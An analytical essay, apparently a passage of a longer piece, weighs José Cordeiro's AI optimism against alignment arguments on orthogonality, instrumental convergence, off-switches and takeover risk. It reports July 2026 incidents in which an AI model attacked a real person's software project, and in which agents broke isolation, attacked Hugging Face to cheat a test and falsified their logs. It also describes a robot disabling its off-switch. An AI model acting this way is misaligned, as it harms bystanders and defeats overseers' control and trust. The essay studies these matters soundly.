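Minsky's printed answer was slightly different: "Yes, but they will be our children." He may have used Cordeiro's version on another occasion, and he did write that it makes little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them". But children are separate from their parents and usually outlive them. Parents are glad to have clever children because they expect to share a good deal with them, including some affection. They would feel differently about a clever stranger who wanted to take their home. Cordeiro assumes that the machines will care about us when he calls them descendants, but Kohler was asking whether they would.

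Cordeiro could have pointed out a weakness in the chimpanzee comparison. Chimpanzees did not design human beings, whereas people are designing AI and can try to make it care about them. "By humans for humans" hints at this, but it works only if the designers succeed. His astronomical reply doesn't depend on their success because it relies on the size of the universe. But the universe was just as big when people began clearing the chimpanzees' forests, which they did because the forests were close by and the land was useful.

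### A little sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), an American researcher who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, responds to this kind of argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He was answering people who want to accelerate AI, not Cordeiro. Some of them argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky accepts that sparing the Earth would take few resources. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, and calculates how much sunlight it would lose by leaving a gap for the Earth.

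Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius *d* is the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. The Earth, with a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometres, blocks a disc of that sphere. Its share is πr² ÷ 4πd², or (r ÷ 2d)², which comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares the Sun's output with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who then had about $170 billion. The same share of his fortune is $77.

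Arnault has $170 billion and can easily afford to send you $77, but he won't. Yudkowsky writes that Arnault could spend it on an expensive biscuit "if he wanted to", and what he wants matters far more here than how much he has. Similarly, a superintelligence with no interest in people would have slightly less of everything it did want if it left the gap.

Much of the universe is also far away. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) notes that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the next star is 4.25 light-years away. At a tenth of the speed of light, the journey would take more than forty years. A superintelligence could set out for other stars and still want the Sun in the meantime.

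People might hope to trade for their sunlight, but the economic argument for trade assumes that both sides go on existing. Economists have known for two centuries that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each makes thirty of both for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades thirty buns for fifteen of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours. This calculation doesn't show that Sylvania's work is worth more to Freedonia than Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many were sent to glue factories because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

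An AI with more limited goals might take a few gigawatts of power and stop. Yudkowsky answers that the company that built it would consider it a failure and build another. He may be too confident, since a company might well want an AI that stops, but its competitors would have to want the same.

The comparison with Arnault is imperfect because he gives to charity, and because people on Earth would be asking to keep sunlight they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift to a stranger. But these differences would help only if an AI cared about charity or about who had the sunlight first.

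Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, thinks an AI might care a little about humans. In a 2023 online exchange with Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, he argued that people give some weight to the wishes of much weaker creatures, and that an AI might too, even if it gave them only a trillionth of its attention. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, broadly agrees with him.

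A trillionth of the Sun's output would be more than enough to power every human body. Yudkowsky puts the power that a body runs on at 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for eight billion people. A trillionth of the Sun's output is almost five hundred times that, though it is too little to keep the whole Earth in daylight. If the AI had a hundred billion suns to draw on, a trillionth of their light would be enough for some two hundred million Earths. The size of the universe does help here, as Cordeiro thought it would, because an AI with more resources could spare people by giving up a smaller share of them. But the AI would still have to care about people at least slightly, and in the right way. An AI that cared slightly about a distorted idea of people might keep something alive that we would not recognise as living a good life, and one that saw free people as a threat would have to weigh that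 threat as well as the sunlight they used.

Christiano does not think this removes the danger. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%. By his estimate, most people would survive about half of the possible takeovers, but they would have no more say in their future than Kohler's chimpanzees have in theirs.

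## Where do alignment researchers and his own associates disagree with him?

Many people who worry about AI agree with Cordeiro that machines will become far more intelligent than humans within a few decades, and that such machines could cure diseases and make the world much richer. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants the kind of AI that Cordeiro describes. In an October 2025 interview with The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, Tegmark said that most people want tools they can control, such as AI that cures cancer or prevents traffic accidents. But he thinks a superintelligence would be more like a new species than a tool.

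Cordeiro expects machines that are smarter than everyone to keep helping people. Alignment researchers think they will do so only if someone works out how to make them, and nobody has yet.

### Can a machine be brilliant and not care about people?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out the standard argument for worrying about AI. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. His *orthogonality thesis* is that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. (A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.) For example, a brilliant machine could have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal.

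This sounds odd because the clever people we know care about many other things. Bostrom replies that we have only met human minds, which are all very similar. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or its young because it would have evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these.

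The thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't show that a superintelligence is likely to have a strange goal, and Bostrom accepts that people might manage to build one that values human welfare. But it means that nobody can infer from a machine's great intelligence that it will be kind.

### The robot that fetches coffee

An interviewer for The World asked Tegmark whether people could just unplug a superintelligence. He said no, and compared it to trying to unplug a heat-seeking missile fired at your plane. The comparison is incomplete, because whoever fired the missile wanted it to hit you, while an AI company wants its product to obey.

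Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* gives a reason the product might not obey. Some things are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals tend to seek them. His examples include staying in operation, keeping the same goals, and acquiring knowledge, technology and resources. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

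The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* retells an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, about a robot whose only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee. Suppose it succeeds 99% of the time if nobody interferes, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. Disabling its off-switch before setting out raises that to 99%. The robot has a reason to do this because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off, even though it isn't afraid of dying and has nothing against its owner.

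To avoid being turned off, a robot has to understand what its switch does and be able to reach it, and many machines don't meet these conditions. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives the example of a chess robot, which should avoid being turned off because it can't play chess when it is off. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program only searches through chess moves and that its goal has no meaning outside the game, so it will never consider doing anything about its plug. This is true of chess programs, including the strongest ones. But companies now build agents that write software and use the internet to finish a task, and these agents can consider a much wider range of actions.

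A modest goal may not be enough to make a machine safe either. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could keep using more resources to check the count, as long as checking didn't conflict with its goals. Marvin Minsky, Cordeiro's old teacher, suggested that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the Earth into computers to help it. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures without doing anything like this, but none of them was able to take over the planet, so this is weak evidence about a machine that could.

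Designers can try to give the robot a better goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that a robot has a reason to leave its switch alone if it wants what its owner wants but isn't sure what that is. An owner who reaches for the switch probably knows something the robot doesn't. This reason gets weaker the more mistakes the owner makes, so a robot that shared Cordeiro's opinion of human stupidity would have less reason to let its owner switch it off.

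### What Cordeiro would have to deny

Bostrom's argument doesn't apply to AI if it remains a tool without goals of its own, like the phone in Cordeiro's comparison. But robots that demand rights do have goals, so Cordeiro needs another reason to think those goals will be good for people.

Bostrom discusses two ways a superintelligence's goals could come from humans, and both resemble things Cordeiro told Kohler. If the designers are competent, a superintelligence will have the goals they intended, which would support Cordeiro's "by humans for humans". If it starts as a copy of a human mind, it may inherit human motives, which would support his description of post-humans as our descendants. But Bostrom warns that copying or enhancing a mind could corrupt its values.

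Cordeiro comes close to denying the orthogonality thesis when he says that post-humans will have more love and empathy as well as more intelligence. His view has some merit, because cooperation usually benefits those who cooperate, so a clever machine might learn to treat others well. Bostrom's answer is that a machine that cooperates only for its own benefit will stop when it no longer benefits. If his pi-calculating machine expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, it would turn on people at once. To be reliable, the machine would have to care about people for their own sake, and somebody would have to make it care. In his answers so far, Cordeiro assumes this will happen without arguing for it.

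### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in two separate tests did harmful things that nobody had asked them to do. Before then, a sceptic could say that all this was just philosophy.

In one test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating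 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious.

Mythos 5 had described this stranger as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to see whether this was an honest mistake. They added more and more evidence to the model's notes that the person was real and was not part of the exercise. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking. Even when the notes also told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. The researchers think the model was probably engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it finish its task.

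This is much closer to Russell's coffee robot than to *The Terminator*. The institute gave the model a legitimate task, and the model used a harmful method to do it.

The same researchers then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 never did. Cordeiro could fairly cite this as a problem that engineers found and fixed within months. But these later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from this. OpenAI's newer models attacked more often than its older ones. GPT-5.5 attacked in 0% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model usually concluded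 that the results it saw were fake.

In the other incident, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. METR also found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and had done so on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

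These agents were only trying to pass a test, but they gathered information, organised themselves and tried to cover their tracks, as instrumental convergence predicts. They didn't act desperate to survive, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This also fits Bostrom's view, since he expects software that can copy itself to put its goal ahead of the survival of any one copy.

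Both incidents show that companies can't yet reliably keep their agents to their assigned tasks. In Cordeiro's terms, these agents were complementing people, since they were doing work people had given them, but they still got out of control. The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. None of the agents was trying to take over the world or was close to being able to, and investigators could later work out much of what the agents had done. Both incidents also took place in hacking tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about how far their findings apply elsewhere.

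In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack a major warning shot and added that it might be the last. The agents in this attack left a very long trail, but there would be no more warnings like it if more capable agents learned to hide what they were doing.

### Kurzweil, Wood and Glenn

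Some of the people closest to Cordeiro take the danger more seriously than he does. The most important is Kurzweil, because Cordeiro gets his forecast dates from him. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that no purely technical strategy can protect people against a hostile superintelligence, because a greater intelligence will always get around the defences of a lesser one. He hoped that AI would absorb good values from the society that built it, and thought the best protection was to strengthen those values now. He remains an optimist, but his 2024 sequel has a chapter called "Peril", which deals with alignment as well as misuse.

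David Wood, who wrote *The Death of Death* with Cordeiro, goes further in *The Singularity Principles* (2022), a book about how to manage what its subtitle calls "cataclysmically disruptive technologies". He criticises several bad habits among people who talk about the singularity, including certainty about the date or the outcome, opposition to all regulation, and what he calls "singularity risk complacency". Cordeiro's "not at all" to the Peruvian interviewer is a good example of that complacency, whether or not Wood had him in mind. Wood agrees with Cordeiro about ageing, which shows that a person can want to live indefinitely and still be frightened of AI.

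Natasha Vita-More has run Humanity+, where Cordeiro was vice-chair, and her view is somewhere in between. She told Lumbreras, in *El posthumano podría ser más refinado emocionalmente que las personas actuales*, that the threats from AI are "more theoretical than actual, but this does not lessen the consequences." She also said that a post-human with no biological part might understand love differently from us, whereas Cordeiro promised Kohler more love without specifying what kind.

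Cordeiro says the danger of AGI escaping human control doesn't worry him, but his own network, the Millennium Project, treats it as urgent. Jerome Glenn, who heads the project, has spent several years on how governments should manage the arrival of AGI. He chaired an expert panel that included Russell and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio for the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly. The panel's 2025 report warned that AGI could escape human control and called for a global observatory, a system for certifying that AGI is safe, and a UN convention.

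### Does Cordeiro want AI regulated?

Cordeiro has said very little about regulating AI. He told the Brazilian senators that new technologies need regulation, but also that government would become irrelevant. He told Reason that the heavy regulation of American medicine was "a tragedy", because a patient had to fly to South America for an experimental anti-ageing treatment. We can't infer his view of AI regulation from this, since someone could consistently want fewer rules for a patient who risks her own body and more for a company that puts everyone at risk by building a superintelligence.

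Several open letters have appeared since Cordeiro gave his interviews and lectures on AI risk, including the March 2023 letter that Musk signed and an October 2025 statement in favor of banning superintelligence until experts agree that it is safe to develop. The interviews and lectures therefore don't show whether he would sign. A missing signature would not prove much, since Kurzweil thinks the dangers are real but declined to sign the 2023 letter because he found its wording too vague and doubted that the laboratories could coordinate.

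### A critic of both sides

In February 2026, Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher of science at the University of Málaga, wrote in *El apocalipsis* that visions of an AI apocalypse are worth as little as the opposite "ultra-optimism", because both are far too sure about things that nobody knows. He told Catalán, in *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*, that research on longer life is serious and that AI is very useful in medicine. But he thinks that uploading a mind to a machine will always be science fiction, and he doesn't believe immortality is possible. He also advises people not to trust the promises of technology entrepreneurs, who need to impress investors.

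Diéguez's best objection to Cordeiro concerns the post-humans. He describes a 2025 gathering in San Francisco where guests discussed what should happen to humanity after superintelligence. One proposed building a machine that could learn to do good, so that humanity would at least leave a moral heir. Diéguez asks why we should care whether whatever exists after we are gone shares our idea of goodness. Cordeiro says he wishes the post-humans the best, but most people asking about extinction want to know what will happen to themselves and their children.

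Diéguez is less convincing when he treats both sides as equally mistaken. He makes fun of the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at one in ten. But Ord's figure leaves a 90% chance that it won't happen, so he isn't claiming to know the future. Someone who says there is nothing to worry about has to be much surer than that, so uncertainty counts more against Cordeiro than against Ord.

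Diéguez thinks the urgent task is to limit Silicon Valley's power, which he considers easier than containing AI itself. He points out that aviation has benefited from very strict rules, and he sees no reason why AI should be an exception. He also doubts that AGI is feasible, though that doubt has become harder to maintain during 2026.

### The best case for optimism

Other optimists have better arguments than Cordeiro's. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* argues that people who fear AI are thinking of it as an animal. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but people decide what an AI's goals are, so a properly designed one need not resist being switched off. Bostrom agrees that a machine may place no value on its own survival, but argues that it may still try to keep running to achieve some other goal, as the coffee robot does. The article's argument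 also assumes that the AI is properly designed, which is what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a stronger case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and governments are slow to adopt new tools and have good reasons to be careful. A company won't let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a machine that misunderstood its instructions as badly as Bostrom's would fail long before it could do much damage. They also don't want to rely on alignment alone, because engineers can restrict what a system can access, monitor it, and install the equivalent of circuit breakers.

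The incidents of July 2026 partly support them. Both happened in tests, and AISI has since tightened its security and stopped routinely giving models internet access during these tests. This is how industries normally become safer. But OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents was also an ordinary precaution, and it failed. A company can also learn less from its model's good record in small tasks if the model can recognise a test and behave better during it.

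Cordeiro would have trouble using this argument in any case. Narayanan and Kapoor are calm because they expect change to be slow enough for people to notice and correct mistakes, while he tells his audiences that half the progress will come in the last step. They also doubt that any machine will become superintelligent in the way he predicts.
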